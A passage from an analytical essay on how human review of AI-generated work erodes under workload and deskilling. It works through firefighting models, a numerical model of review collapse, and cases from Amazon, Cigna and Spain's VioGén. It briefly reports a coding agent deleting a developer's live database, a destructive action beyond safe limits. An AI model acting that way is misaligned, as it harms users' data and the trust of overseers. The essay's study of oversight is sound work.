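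| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. If the approach itself made the difference, an organisation could avoid much of the loss of skill with little extra time. But people under pressure to produce may well delegate.

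The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it did not measure how much either group remembered a month later. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also tested people immediately, in trials with 1,222 participants. In one trial, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then everyone solved three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others.

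That gap was probably too large, because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. When they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the AI group scored 71% and the group without AI scored 77%. People who said they had mainly used the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. Ten or fifteen minutes can hardly erase anyone's knowledge of fractions, so the participants may have lost the habit of making an effort, which is closer to a lapse of attention than to a loss of skill.

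Longer studies also mostly find slower learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite student competitions. People who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often, so the correlation doesn't establish that AI held them back.

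Some results suggest that AI help need not erode skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the study compared only six doctors. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make a series of decisions and had no detectable effect on their later performance. In another experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered school students' later scores, but a version designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm.

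### Doing the task and checking it

Most of these studies measured how well people do a task, which is not quite the same as checking somebody else's work. An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas without AI might still be good at noticing when the AI has marked a harmless fold, but neither colonoscopy team tested that.

Writing and reviewing code probably require many of the same skills, since it is hard to find a fault in code one doesn't understand. But a reviewer could forget a language's syntax and still recognise a dangerous design. Evidence that people write worse code without AI would therefore not prove that they also review code less well.

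| | Doing the task | Checking the work |
|---|---|---|
| Losing an old skill | Budzyń and colleagues found a fall, Pedersen and colleagues no lasting change | Almost no direct evidence |
| Failing to acquire a new one | Bastani and colleagues found less learning with unrestricted AI | Shen and Tamkin found lower scores, especially in debugging |

The closest test of how checking changes over time is a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, also cited by Trattner, in which people judged whether claims were true. They did better while the AI was helping. Over the weeks, their accuracy before each session's AI help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after that help declined. The study had no group that practised without AI, so boredom or harder claims might explain the decline.

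Trattner writes that in a convincing study, researchers would randomly assign people to practise checking claims with or without AI, wait, and then test them on new claims without it. Even this could only show that one group had learned less than the other. To show that people had lost a skill, researchers would also need comparable measurements from before and after.

Failure to acquire the skill may matter more to an organisation in the long run, because it can lower a team's skill even if no individual gets worse. Suppose every reviewer starts at 90%, a fifth of the team leaves each year, and the replacements, who learned the job with AI, reach only 70%. After three years, about half the team are replacements and average skill is 80%. Each person's record is steady, so a manager who compares reviewers with their own past results would find nothing wrong, but the team would miss more errors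 and reach its tipping point at a lower load.

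## How repairing missed errors takes time from review

Reviewers who hurry or lose skill approve more faulty outputs, and repairing these leaves less time for later reviews. A team is firefighting when repairing past errors takes up the time it needs to prevent new ones. Firefighting resembles the capability trap, but it can start after one bad month, even in a team whose skills are intact.

### Engineers with two projects

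*Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) models a company that launches one product a year. Each product takes two years to develop, so the engineers always have two projects under way. In a project's first year they do preventive work, such as finding out what customers need. In its second year they design and test the product, and redo whatever fails the tests. If they skip preventive work this year, more design tasks fail next year.

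When time is short, the engineers in the model work on the project closer to launch. Repenning took this rule from real firms, where one project manager said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch". Late repairs therefore take time from prevention, which leads to more late repairs a year later.

Let f be the share of the preventive work that the engineers complete in a year. The share of design tasks that fail in the following year is

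failure rate = unavoidable part + avoidable part × (1 − f)

A repaired task can fail again, so design work that would take D hours without failures takes D ÷ (1 − failure rate) hours in total. Only the hours left over go to preventive work on the next product.

In an invented example, a company's design work would take 300 hours a year if nothing failed, and its preventive work takes 100. 10% of design tasks fail if the engineers do all the preventive work, and 50% fail if they do none. The company then needs about 433 hours a year if it does all the preventive work, and 600 if it does none, because its engineers have to redo more failed tasks. If it has 500 hours, it can settle into doing either all the preventive work or none of it, depending on where it starts.

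| Preventive work done this year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 30% | 16% | none |

The tipping point in this example is about 37% of the preventive work. A company that does more than this in a bad year recovers by itself, while one that does less keeps getting worse, even if its workload returns to normal.

If managers cut the 500 hours to 450, the tipping point rises from 37% to 75%, and a much smaller disruption can push the company past it. The cut looks harmless because the company can still do all its preventive work.

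A small difference in workload can determine whether a company recovers. In Repenning's simulations, the company recovered when the number of tasks rose by 20% for one year, but never recovered when it rose by 25% for the same period.

Such a trap exists only if the staff have enough time when they do the preventive work and too little when they don't. With more than 600 hours, the company in the example would recover from any shock, but it would be paying for the hours that prevention is supposed to save. With fewer than 433, it would slide into firefighting even without a shock. There would also be no trap if preventive work took more time than it saved, because skipping it would then be sensible.

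### Alpha and Beta

*Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development* (Rahmandad, 2005) compared two software products, Alpha and Beta, made by the same large company. Alpha had about 150 development staff and had once led its market, but its releases had become late and full of faults. Beta had more than 80 staff and delivered good releases on time. Urgent repairs for individual customers occupied 30% to 50% of Alpha's development staff, but less than 10% of Beta's.

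Rahmandad built a simulation from interviews and company records to explain how similar teams could end up so far apart. It starts with an equation for the number of new features a team releases each month:

release rate = staff × productivity × (1 − error rate × share of errors caught in testing)

Features that fail testing go back to the developers, which reduces the number the team releases. If ten developers each write one feature a month, 40% of the features are faulty, and testing catches 90% of the faulty ones, then 36% of all features go back. The team releases the remaining 6.4 features a month.

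Pressure is the amount of work due by a deadline compared with the staff time available. It changes two terms of the equation. Developers under pressure work faster, by as much as 40% according to an estimate Rahmandad cites, but they make more errors because they skip code reviews and write less detailed specifications. In the following table, the rows after the first are invented to show how the two effects combine.

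| Pressure | Features written per developer | Error rate | Features released by ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 40% | 6.4 |
| Raised | 1.2 | 45% | 7.1 |
| High | 1.4 | 60% | 6.4 |
| Extreme | 1.4 | 70% | 5.2 |

As pressure rises, the team's output first increases and then falls. Suppose customers want 6.4 features a month, which the team can deliver indefinitely at normal pressure. A small surge in requests raises the pressure, the team releases 7.1 features a month, and the backlog shrinks again. But if the surge pushes the team beyond high pressure, it releases fewer than 6.4. The backlog then grows, which raises the pressure and lowers output further.

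The tipping point is therefore the "high" row, past the peak of the hump, where output has fallen back to the level of demand. A team slightly past the peak gets less done than it could, but it still releases more than customers ask for and will recover.

In Rahmandad's simulation, demand was normally six features a month. When it rose to ten for four months and then returned to six, the team caught up. When it rose to thirteen for four months, output fell and stayed low, and the backlog kept growing long after demand had returned to six. The two surges differed by only 12 features, or two months of normal demand.

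A team that normally works close to its peak output has little protection against decline. If customers in the example regularly wanted 7.1 features a month, the team would normally be working at the tipping point, and any disturbance could start the decline. Managers who aim for the highest possible output therefore also choose the most fragile arrangement.

### How managers overshoot

Rahmandad points out that, by the equation alone, a team could release more features by testing less, since fewer would come back for rework. This is true only if nobody has to deal with the faults that testing missed.

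Rahmandad therefore added the work that faults create later. Developers have to repair faults that customers discover and fix old bugs when they prepare the next release. One supposedly minor release of Alpha contained more than 1,000 bug fixes and took as much work as a major one. Faults that remain in the code also make developers more likely to introduce new ones, because they build on code that doesn't work as they expect.

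This repair work creates the adaptation trap. Managers who don't know how much work a team can handle may raise the load slightly, and raise it again if output improves. This is a sensible way to find the best workload if results arrive quickly. But the repair work arrives from the field months later, and until then the team's output is higher than it can sustain. The managers may pass the sustainable workload while every figure they have is still improving.

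How far they overshoot depends on how quickly they raise the load and how long the repairs take to arrive. If they add 5% a month and repairs arrive after six months, the load is already 34% higher by the time the first increase leads to any repairs. At 10% a month, it is 77% higher.

Faults can take a long time to surface. In November 2026, Microsoft's cloud office services were down worldwide for about a day. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* reports Microsoft's early explanation that a network upgrade had introduced a fault that stayed hidden until a later change exposed it. Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but a fault in AI-written code could stay hidden in the same way.

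*Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) presents the final version of the theory, in which well-intentioned managers systematically overload their own organisation. *Tipping point failure and robustness in single development projects* extends the tipping-point idea from a series of projects to a single project.

The case study is better evidence that the mechanism is plausible than that it caused Alpha's decline. Rahmandad chose Alpha and Beta because they had performed so differently, and built the model from the same two cases it explains. Alpha had also been through several acquisitions and mergers, which might have damaged it anyway. The share of staff doing urgent repairs fits the theory well, but a product whose code was poor for some other reason would also need many repairs.

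### A pile of small interruptions

Firefighting in product development takes months or years, but *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) describes a similar collapse that takes minutes. The paper draws on accounts of disasters such as the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew of one plane had faced a series of ordinary problems, including unclear radio messages, drifting cloud, a narrow runway and a limit on their working hours. Rudolph and Repenning wanted to know whether the number of such problems could cause a disaster even if people knew how to handle each one.

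In their model, unresolved interruptions pile up and cause stress. Moderate stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them slower and more prone to mistakes. Performance therefore again rises and then falls as stress grows, with a tipping point. The simulated team recovered when the rate of interruptions rose by 100% for one minute, but collapsed when it rose by 120% for the same length of time.

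Interruptions that arrive irregularly can have the same effect even if their average rate doesn't increase. The simulated team coped throughout when interruptions averaged ten a minute with little variation. When Rudolph and Repenning doubled the variation, a cluster of interruptions after about an hour pushed the team past its tipping point. Even in the steadiest conditions they tested, the time to collapse ranged from 78 minutes to more than ten days, so a team that has coped so far may have been lucky.

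Rudolph and Repenning's model might apply, though imperfectly, to a developer who supervises several AI agents at once and has to answer their questions and permission prompts. An agent that asks for permission usually waits for the answer, so one agent can't pile up prompts the way a radio can pile up messages. The developer can also clear any prompt immediately by approving it. In the model, an interruption that someone handles badly stays in the pile, whereas a bad approval leaves the queue and may need repair weeks later.

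The stress curve is disputed. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for tasks that people must finish within minutes or hours, but acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find it. The curve could help explain why reviewers make poor approval decisions during one afternoon, but it is a weak basis for explaining why review declines over a year.

### What the terms mean in AI review

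None of these models describes people checking AI output, but most of their terms have a counterpart there.

| In the models | In AI review |
|---|---|
| Demand for features | Output volume (V) |
| Staff | Reviewer hours (H) minus the hours spent on repair |
| Productivity | Reviews per hour (60 ÷ m) |
| Error rate | Error rate of the AI (p) |
| Share of errors caught in testing | Detection rate (d) |
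| Urgent repairs for customers | Repair of escaped errors |
| Preventive work | Careful reading, and the practice that keeps up skill (S) |
| Interruptions | Permission prompts and questions from agents |

With these substitutions, Rahmandad's equation becomes

outputs approved = (H − repair hours) × (60 ÷ m) × (1 − p × d)

Pressure makes software developers write more faulty code, whereas it makes reviewers miss more of the AI's errors. This lowers the detection rate (d) but doesn't directly change the AI's error rate (p). In the equation, a lower d increases the number of outputs approved, because reviewers send fewer back.

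Before any repairs, the team with 200 reviewer hours a week and an error rate of 10% approves about 366 outputs a week if each review takes 30 minutes and catches 85.5% of errors. If each review takes 15 minutes and catches 70%, the team approves 744. Without repairs, more pressure always seems to increase output. Output falls only when repairs start to take up reviewer hours.

The adaptation trap is probably more dangerous in AI review than it was for Alpha. When Alpha's developers hurried, testing caught some of their errors within weeks, which gave their managers at least some warning. Review is itself the test of the AI's work, so if reviewers hurry, there may be no warning until something breaks.

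Shorter reviews save the team time overall only if repairs are quick enough. In the earlier example, 30-minute reviews took about 16 more hours than 15-minute reviews for each additional error they caught. If the reviewers can repair an escaped error in less than 16 hours, the shorter reviews reduce their total work. Customers may still suffer from the errors, but that change alone won't leave the reviewers with less time. If a repair takes 30 hours, the reviewers spend almost twice as much time on it later as they save now. The threshold falls as reviews get shorter, because the first few minutes of reading catch the most errors. A team that keeps cutting its review time is therefore likely to end up creating more work than it saves.

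The loop also requires that repairs take time from the people who review. If a separate team does the repairs, an organisation can have a serious quality problem without losing reviewer hours. AI agents can also do some of the repairs, which could weaken the loop considerably. But each repair by an agent also needs review, so some of the work returns to the reviewers.

### Incidents with AI-written code

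Amazon is the best-known possible case of firefighting caused by AI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amazon's retail website had suffered four high-severity incidents in a single week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune adds that the reference to AI was gone from the note by the time of the meeting.

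Amazon disputes most of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, the outages are poor evidence that reviewers were missing faults in AI-written code. The wiki incident resembles another part of Rahmandad's model, in which old, unfixed faults cause new ones.

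Amazon also denies that AI caused an earlier disruption at its cloud division, in December 2025. Engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. GeekWire quotes Amazon as saying that someone had misconfigured an access role, and that this could have happened with any tool.

Accounts of how Amazon changed its review rules also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which every change needed two reviews. That rule, in NDTV's account, did not single out AI, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial.

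A rule like this belongs to a balancing loop, because incidents lead to more review, but it also uses up reviewer hours. In 200 hours, a team can give 400 changes one 30-minute review each, or 200 changes two. Unless managers add reviewers or accept fewer changes, the reviewers have to hurry, and two hurried reviews may not be much better than one careful one. Public reports do not say whether Amazon added reviewers or accepted fewer changes.

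Individual engineers describe other parts of the loop. One told The Guardian that her work at Amazon was now mostly fixing what AI had broken, while managers insisted on speed. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another, anonymous engineer, who said people were becoming so reliant on AI that they stopped reviewing the code altogether. Both accounts fit firefighting, but two unhappy employees can't establish how a company as large as Amazon works.

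The survey evidence is broader but not much stronger. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, asked 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British firms about AI-written code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% linked AI coding tools to at least one production incident or outage in the previous six months. The leaders also said that their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. The debugging hours include work on faults that engineers find before release. There is also no comparison from before the firms used AI, so the survey doesn't show whether debugging time has risen, as the loop would predict, or fallen.

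Some evidence suggests that repairs fall on the people best able to review. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. An engineer in London told Nolan that when software built by less experienced staff using AI broke, a senior or principal engineer had to fix it. But senior developers may also notice more of the faults, and time spent fixing them doesn't necessarily come out of review time.

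Some incidents seem to lead to more caution. Claude Code deleted a live database belonging to Alexey Grigorev, a developer, who recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. Nolan reports that Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent carry out changes from start to finish, and urged others to build in safeguards. Unlike most missed errors, this one caused an immediate loss that was clearly connected to what he had done, so it was easy to learn from.

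Anthropic's Claude Code team is trying to spend less time on manual review without causing more regressions (faults in features that used to work) or production incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks and AI reviews, with human approval depending on the risk. If this succeeds, people can spend less time reading code without missing more errors, so the loop never starts.

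None of these cases shows the full loop. The reports of careless review, incidents and time lost to repairs come from different people and companies, and they don't include evidence that the hours spent on repairs made later reviews worse. The company that set out to double its output comes closest to having the necessary records. Its revert rates stayed flat while bug fixes grew faster than other changes, but the researchers had no figures for the hours engineers spent on review or repair.

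A company could use its own records to test whether time spent on repairs leads reviewers to miss more errors. It would need to know how many hours each reviewer spent on repairs each week, and how many of the changes they approved that week later turned out to be faulty. If repairs are taking time from review, reviewers should approve more faulty changes in the weeks when they spend the most time on repairs, even when the number of changes waiting for review is the same.

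## A small model of review decay, worked with numbers

Even without such records, a small model can show how hurried review and repair would affect each other from week to week. The parameters here are illustrative, not estimated from data.

### The rules

The team has 200 reviewer hours a week (H = 200). It first repairs the escaped errors that came to light, at 3 hours each, then divides the remaining time equally among all the week's outputs. If repairs take F hours this week, three equations describe the team:

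m = 60 × (H − F) ÷ V

d = S × (1 − e^(−m/10))

F next week = 3 × p × V × (1 − d), but never more than H

The first equation gives the minutes per review. The second gives the detection rate, assuming that in every seven minutes of reading the reviewer finds about half of the remaining errors they can recognise. The third calculates next week's repairs from this week's escaped errors. At the start, the AI's error rate is 10% (p = 0.1) and reviewer skill is 90% (S = 0.9). The detection rates in earlier examples, 85.5% after 30 minutes and 70% after 15, come from the second equation.

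The model contains only two feedback loops. Hurried reviews prevent a queue (balancing), and the errors they miss take hours from later reviews (reinforcing).

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape in a model where errors that escape review return as work for the same team. In one of its examples, which is also illustrative, 15% of AI-assisted tasks need later repair, which takes about 2.3 hours on average.

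The curve has a little experimental support, though only from AI reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes 540 sessions in which Claude agents worked on drafts that sometimes contained a planted wrong figure. A curve of this kind fitted the results slightly better than a straight line. But in most individual reviews the agent checked either everything or nothing, so the smooth curve described only the average.

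### Where the team settles

If output stays constant, the team usually reaches a steady state in which each week's escaped errors create as much repair work as the team did that week.

| Outputs a week (V) | Repair hours (F) | Minutes per review (m) | Detection rate (d) | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 | 27 | 0.84 | 34 | 6 |
| 500 | 33 | 20 | 0.78 | 39 | 11 |
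| 600 | 57 | 14 | 0.69 | 41 | 19 |
| 700 | 104 | 8 | 0.50 | 35 | 35 |
| 720 | 131 | 6 | 0.39 | 28 | 44 |

Between 400 and 600 outputs, volume rises by half and escaped errors triple. Between 600 and 700, volume rises by only a sixth, but escaped errors nearly double. Caught errors rise and then fall, and the fall could again look like an improvement in the AI.

Above about 722 outputs a week, there is no steady state in which the team still reviews anything. The reason is easiest to see from the total time each output takes, including the average repair time it causes later:

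minutes per output = m + 180 × p × (1 − d)

With no review, an output takes 18 minutes of repair on average. With 27 minutes of review, it takes about 3 minutes of repair, for a total of 30 minutes. The total is lowest, at 16.6 minutes, when each review takes 4.8 minutes. The team has 12,000 minutes a week, so at 16.6 minutes each it can handle about 722 outputs a week.

At that point, reviewers catch only 34% of the faulty outputs. The team can process up to 722 outputs without collapsing, but it can review far fewer than that well. Under Naito's capacity constraint, a team that needs 30 minutes per review is overloaded above 400.

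The 4.8-minute threshold also explains why the collapse is sudden. Shortening reviews saves time overall while they are longer than this, but below it each minute cut creates more than a minute of repair work the following week, so the team has to cut again.

### Seven weeks at 800

Suppose the team has settled at 400 outputs a week and volume then doubles.

| Week at 800 | Repair hours | Minutes per review | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
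|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 13.6 | 0.67 | 53 | 27 |
| 2 | 80 | 9.0 | 0.54 | 43 | 37 |
| 3 | 112 | 6.6 | 0.44 | 35 | 45 |
| 4 | 135 | 4.9 | 0.35 | 28 | 52 |
| 5 | 157 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 20 | 60 |
| 6 | 180 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 10 | 70 |
| 7 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

In the first week, the team has only the repairs left over from its quieter period, so it can spend almost 14 minutes on each review. It misses 27 errors, which take 80 hours to repair in the second week. That leaves 9 minutes for each review, and the team misses 37 errors.

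The team never has a queue, and for three weeks it catches more errors than it did at 400 outputs. The clearest warning is the time it spends on repairs, which quadruples in the second week. By the seventh week, it spends all its time on repairs and approves every output unread. A real team would probably refuse work or get help before then, but the model has no rule for either.

The collapse takes only weeks because the model assumes that every missed error is found a week later. If each error took exactly six months to be found, every row of the table would cover six months and review would take three years to disappear. During the first six months, the team would approve about 27 faulty outputs a week while repairing only 6. The limit would still be 722, but managers would have much less reason to suspect that they had passed it.

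### The same load with two outcomes

If volume falls from 800 back to 700, the collapsed team does not recover. With no review, all 70 weekly errors escape, and repairing them would take 210 hours when the team has only 200. A team that had stayed at 700 would still be spending 8 minutes on each review.

Between about 667 and 722 outputs a week, both a working state and a collapsed state can persist. The lower figure is 12,000 minutes divided by the 18 minutes of repair that an unreviewed output causes. Below 667, repairs no longer fill the week, and even a collapsed team gradually starts reviewing again. At 600 outputs a week, the team is back to almost 14 minutes per review by the seventh week. Repenning's model of product development has two similar stable states with a tipping point between them.

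At 700 outputs, the tipping point is about 179 repair hours. If repairs take longer than that in one week, they take even longer the next, unless the team gets help or less work. The table shows what happens when volume rises temporarily for a team that has settled at 700 outputs.

| Temporary rise | Repair hours in the following week | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One week at 900 | 155 | The team recovers |
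| One week at 1,000 | 182 | Review stops in the eighth week after the rise |
| Two weeks in a row at 900 | 200 | Review stops immediately |

The dividing line for a one-week rise is about 990 outputs. If a team goes just past it, review time falls very slowly at first. After the week at 1,000, reviewers spend about a minute and a half on each output, and this hardly changes for the next few weeks. Volume has returned to normal, so managers could easily think the worst is over, but review stops within a few more weeks.

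After the single week at 900, review time falls to under 4 minutes and takes about three months to return to nearly 8. A second week at 900 within five weeks of the first would push the team past the tipping point, but the team could recover from the same two weeks if they were further apart. Rudolph and Repenning found that their model of interruptions was also sensitive to how closely the interruptions were clustered.

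If the collapsed team at 700 borrows one full-time reviewer for a single week, the extra 40 hours are enough to restart review. Each output gets only about 3 minutes that week, but this prevents enough repair work to leave slightly more time for each output the next week. After about three months, the team is back to almost 8 minutes per output. This result is too optimistic because the model doesn't carry over repairs that the team never had time to do.

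### How skill and the AI's accuracy move the limit

Reviewer skill and the AI's error rate usually change more slowly than the weekly workload. The model holds both fixed, but changing them by hand shows how they affect the limit.

If skill (S) falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the limit falls from about 722 to 696 outputs a week. A team that was stable at 700 then collapses even though its load hasn't changed. This drop in skill is about half the proportional fall that Budzyń and colleagues found in colonoscopy, although that fall may not have been a loss of skill.

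If skill drops to 0.8 all at once, review time takes about eight months to collapse. It falls from 8 minutes to 5 in the first seven weeks, then declines more slowly, at one stage by only about six seconds a week, before it drops to zero. The initial loss of skill causes this final drop, but someone trying to explain it eight months later would probably look for a recent event.

If skill instead shrinks by 1% of its current level each month, as in the earlier example of a team that cancelled its practice, a team at 700 loses its steady state in the tenth month, when skill falls below about 82%. Training has to start well before then if it takes time to work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a general calculation of how much spare skill an organisation needs while it waits for training to take effect. If training took six months to help this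 team, it would have to begin before skill fell below about 87%, less than four months after practice stopped, and even then the team would have no margin for a busy week.

A more accurate AI has a much larger effect. If the error rate (p) halves to 0.05, the limit rises from 722 to about 1,333. The team at 700 can spend 14 minutes on each review instead of 8, and its escaped errors fall from 35 a week to 11. The figure of 11 may be somewhat optimistic, because Naito notes that reviewers disproportionately miss rare errors.

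Halving the error rate also removes the sudden tip. The first minute of a review then saves only about 0.77 minutes of repair, down from about 1.54, so shortening a review never creates more work than it saves. As volume rises, review time shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at 1,333.

A smooth decline can still end in very poor review. At 1,000 outputs, the team with the better AI spends 7 minutes on each and catches only 46% of errors. At 1,300, it spends 1 minute and catches 9%. Repairing errors afterwards now takes the team less time than finding them first, but it may be worse for customers.

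Other parameter choices also remove the tipping point, which requires review to be efficient enough that skipping it wastes time. With the original error rate, the tipping point disappears if repairs take less than about 1.85 hours each. It also disappears if reviewers find errors a third as fast, which is the speed Bartolucci and Vivo use in some of their examples. A team with these slower reviewers would catch only 11% of errors at 600 outputs, so it would be much worse off than the original team despite having no tipping point.

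An improvement in the AI can be dangerous if the organisation expands to use up the whole benefit. Suppose managers respond to the lower error rate by raising output to 1,000 a week, and an update later returns the error rate to 10%. Review time is 7 minutes in the week of the update and about 2 minutes in the next, and review stops in the third week.

The improvement might also reduce reviewers' skill. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much human practice to pay for while an automated checker helps its reviewers. With the least informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, the organisation stops routine practice, and it detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The managers in this example know that skill will decline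 and still choose to save the cost of practice. A more accurate AI author differs from an automated checker, but it also gives an organisation less reason to pay for human skill.

### What the model leaves out

If habituation cut the detection rate by a tenth at every length of review, the limit would fall from 722 to about 698, almost as much as if skill fell to 0.8. The effect might weaken as a team became overloaded, because frequent repairs would remind reviewers that the AI makes mistakes.

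Managers' targets would probably push the team towards the limit without changing it, through the adaptation trap that Rahmandad and Repenning describe. If managers started at 400 outputs and added 5% a month, the twelfth increase would bring volume to 718, just inside the limit, and the thirteenth to 754. The number of approved outputs would rise every month until then. Managers who watched repair hours instead of approved outputs might reduce volume in time, which would add a balancing loop.

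The model discards any repairs beyond 200 hours a week. Carrying them over would make a collapse much harder to reverse. A collapsed team with 800 outputs a week needs 240 hours for repairs and completes 200, so after ten weeks it has 400 hours of old repairs waiting. If volume then fell to 600, new repairs would take 180 hours a week and leave only 20 for the old ones. The team would need 20 weeks to clear them before it reviewed anything. Without carry-over, it would start reviewing again in the second week.

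Unrepaired errors could also lower the limit, because they can lead to new errors, as Rahmandad found in software built on faulty code. If they raised the AI's error rate from 10% to 11%, the limit would fall from 722 to about 676, a larger drop than when skill falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

Real reviewers also don't give every output the same time. If they can tell which outputs are risky, concentrating on those would raise the limit. Bartolucci and Vivo find that such a reviewer does best by skipping any output whose apparent risk of error is below a threshold. The threshold rises with congestion, because each minute of reading delays everything else in the queue. In one of their examples, risky outputs become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Selective reading makes better use of scarce time, but any given output still gets less checking when the team is busiest.

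Hiring would raise the limit in proportion to the added hours, once the new reviewers were fully trained. For a team about to go from 400 to 800 outputs, 22 extra hours a week would be enough to prevent the collapse. If managers waited until review had stopped, they would need more than 40 extra hours a week to restart it without reducing the volume. New reviewers may need help from experienced colleagues, which would reduce the time for review when it was scarcest.

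## Cases from insurance, public agencies, vehicle testing and an AI laboratory

The team in the model starts with adequate review and loses it under a heavy workload. To tell whether a real organisation followed the same course, an investigator would need to know how good its review was at the start, whether it got worse, what pressure the reviewers were under, and whether they learned of their mistakes.

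An American health insurer, the Spanish police and Uber's self-driving car programme have faced criticism for letting people go along with a machine's decisions. Their systems were older and mostly simpler than today's AI agents, but the reviewer's job was similar. OpenAI, by contrast, made control stricter in response to incidents in 2026.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna has an algorithm called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", that checks each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna covers it. If the claim doesn't match the list, it goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

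Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. Reviewing each of those 121,000 claims for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for roughly 30 doctors.

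These doctors could not have reviewed the claims much better by trying harder. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and said that manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors. A former executive said that some colleagues wondered whether the system was legal, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

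Nobody had opened these files even before Cigna put the tests on its PXDX list, so this was not a case of doctors gradually ceasing to read them. Insurers typically have a nurse and then a medical director look at a claim before refusing it. That process can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay such claims without looking. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test unread. It estimated that adding the test to the list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. After the change, Cigna still left the files unopened but refused many of the claims it used to pay.

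The doctors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. This kind of pressure could erode careful review, but the doctors were not reviewing cases carefully to begin with.

Cigna heard about few of its mistakes, since it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong (an invented figure) and those patients appealed at the expected rate, Cigna would have learned of 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials. The original reviewer might learn nothing even from a successful appeal. When Nick van Terheyden, a physician, challenged the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

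Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, no patient went without care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

Two Cigna members have since sued the company in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The case concerns whether the system was lawful, so a verdict for either side would provide little evidence about whether review had declined.

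### A risk score that officers may change

Spain's police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report domestic violence. Officers answer questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that determines what protection the woman receives. The system had handled 600,000 cases by January 2020, or nearly 50,000 a year, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

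Police officers may change the risk level that Viogén assigns, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. Eticas concludes that the police are leaving the decision to the software.

The 95% alone does not establish that. If the software's level is wrong in 6% of cases and every change the officers make is correct, they are fixing five errors out of six, which is excellent review. If the software is wrong in 30% of cases, they are fixing at most one in six.

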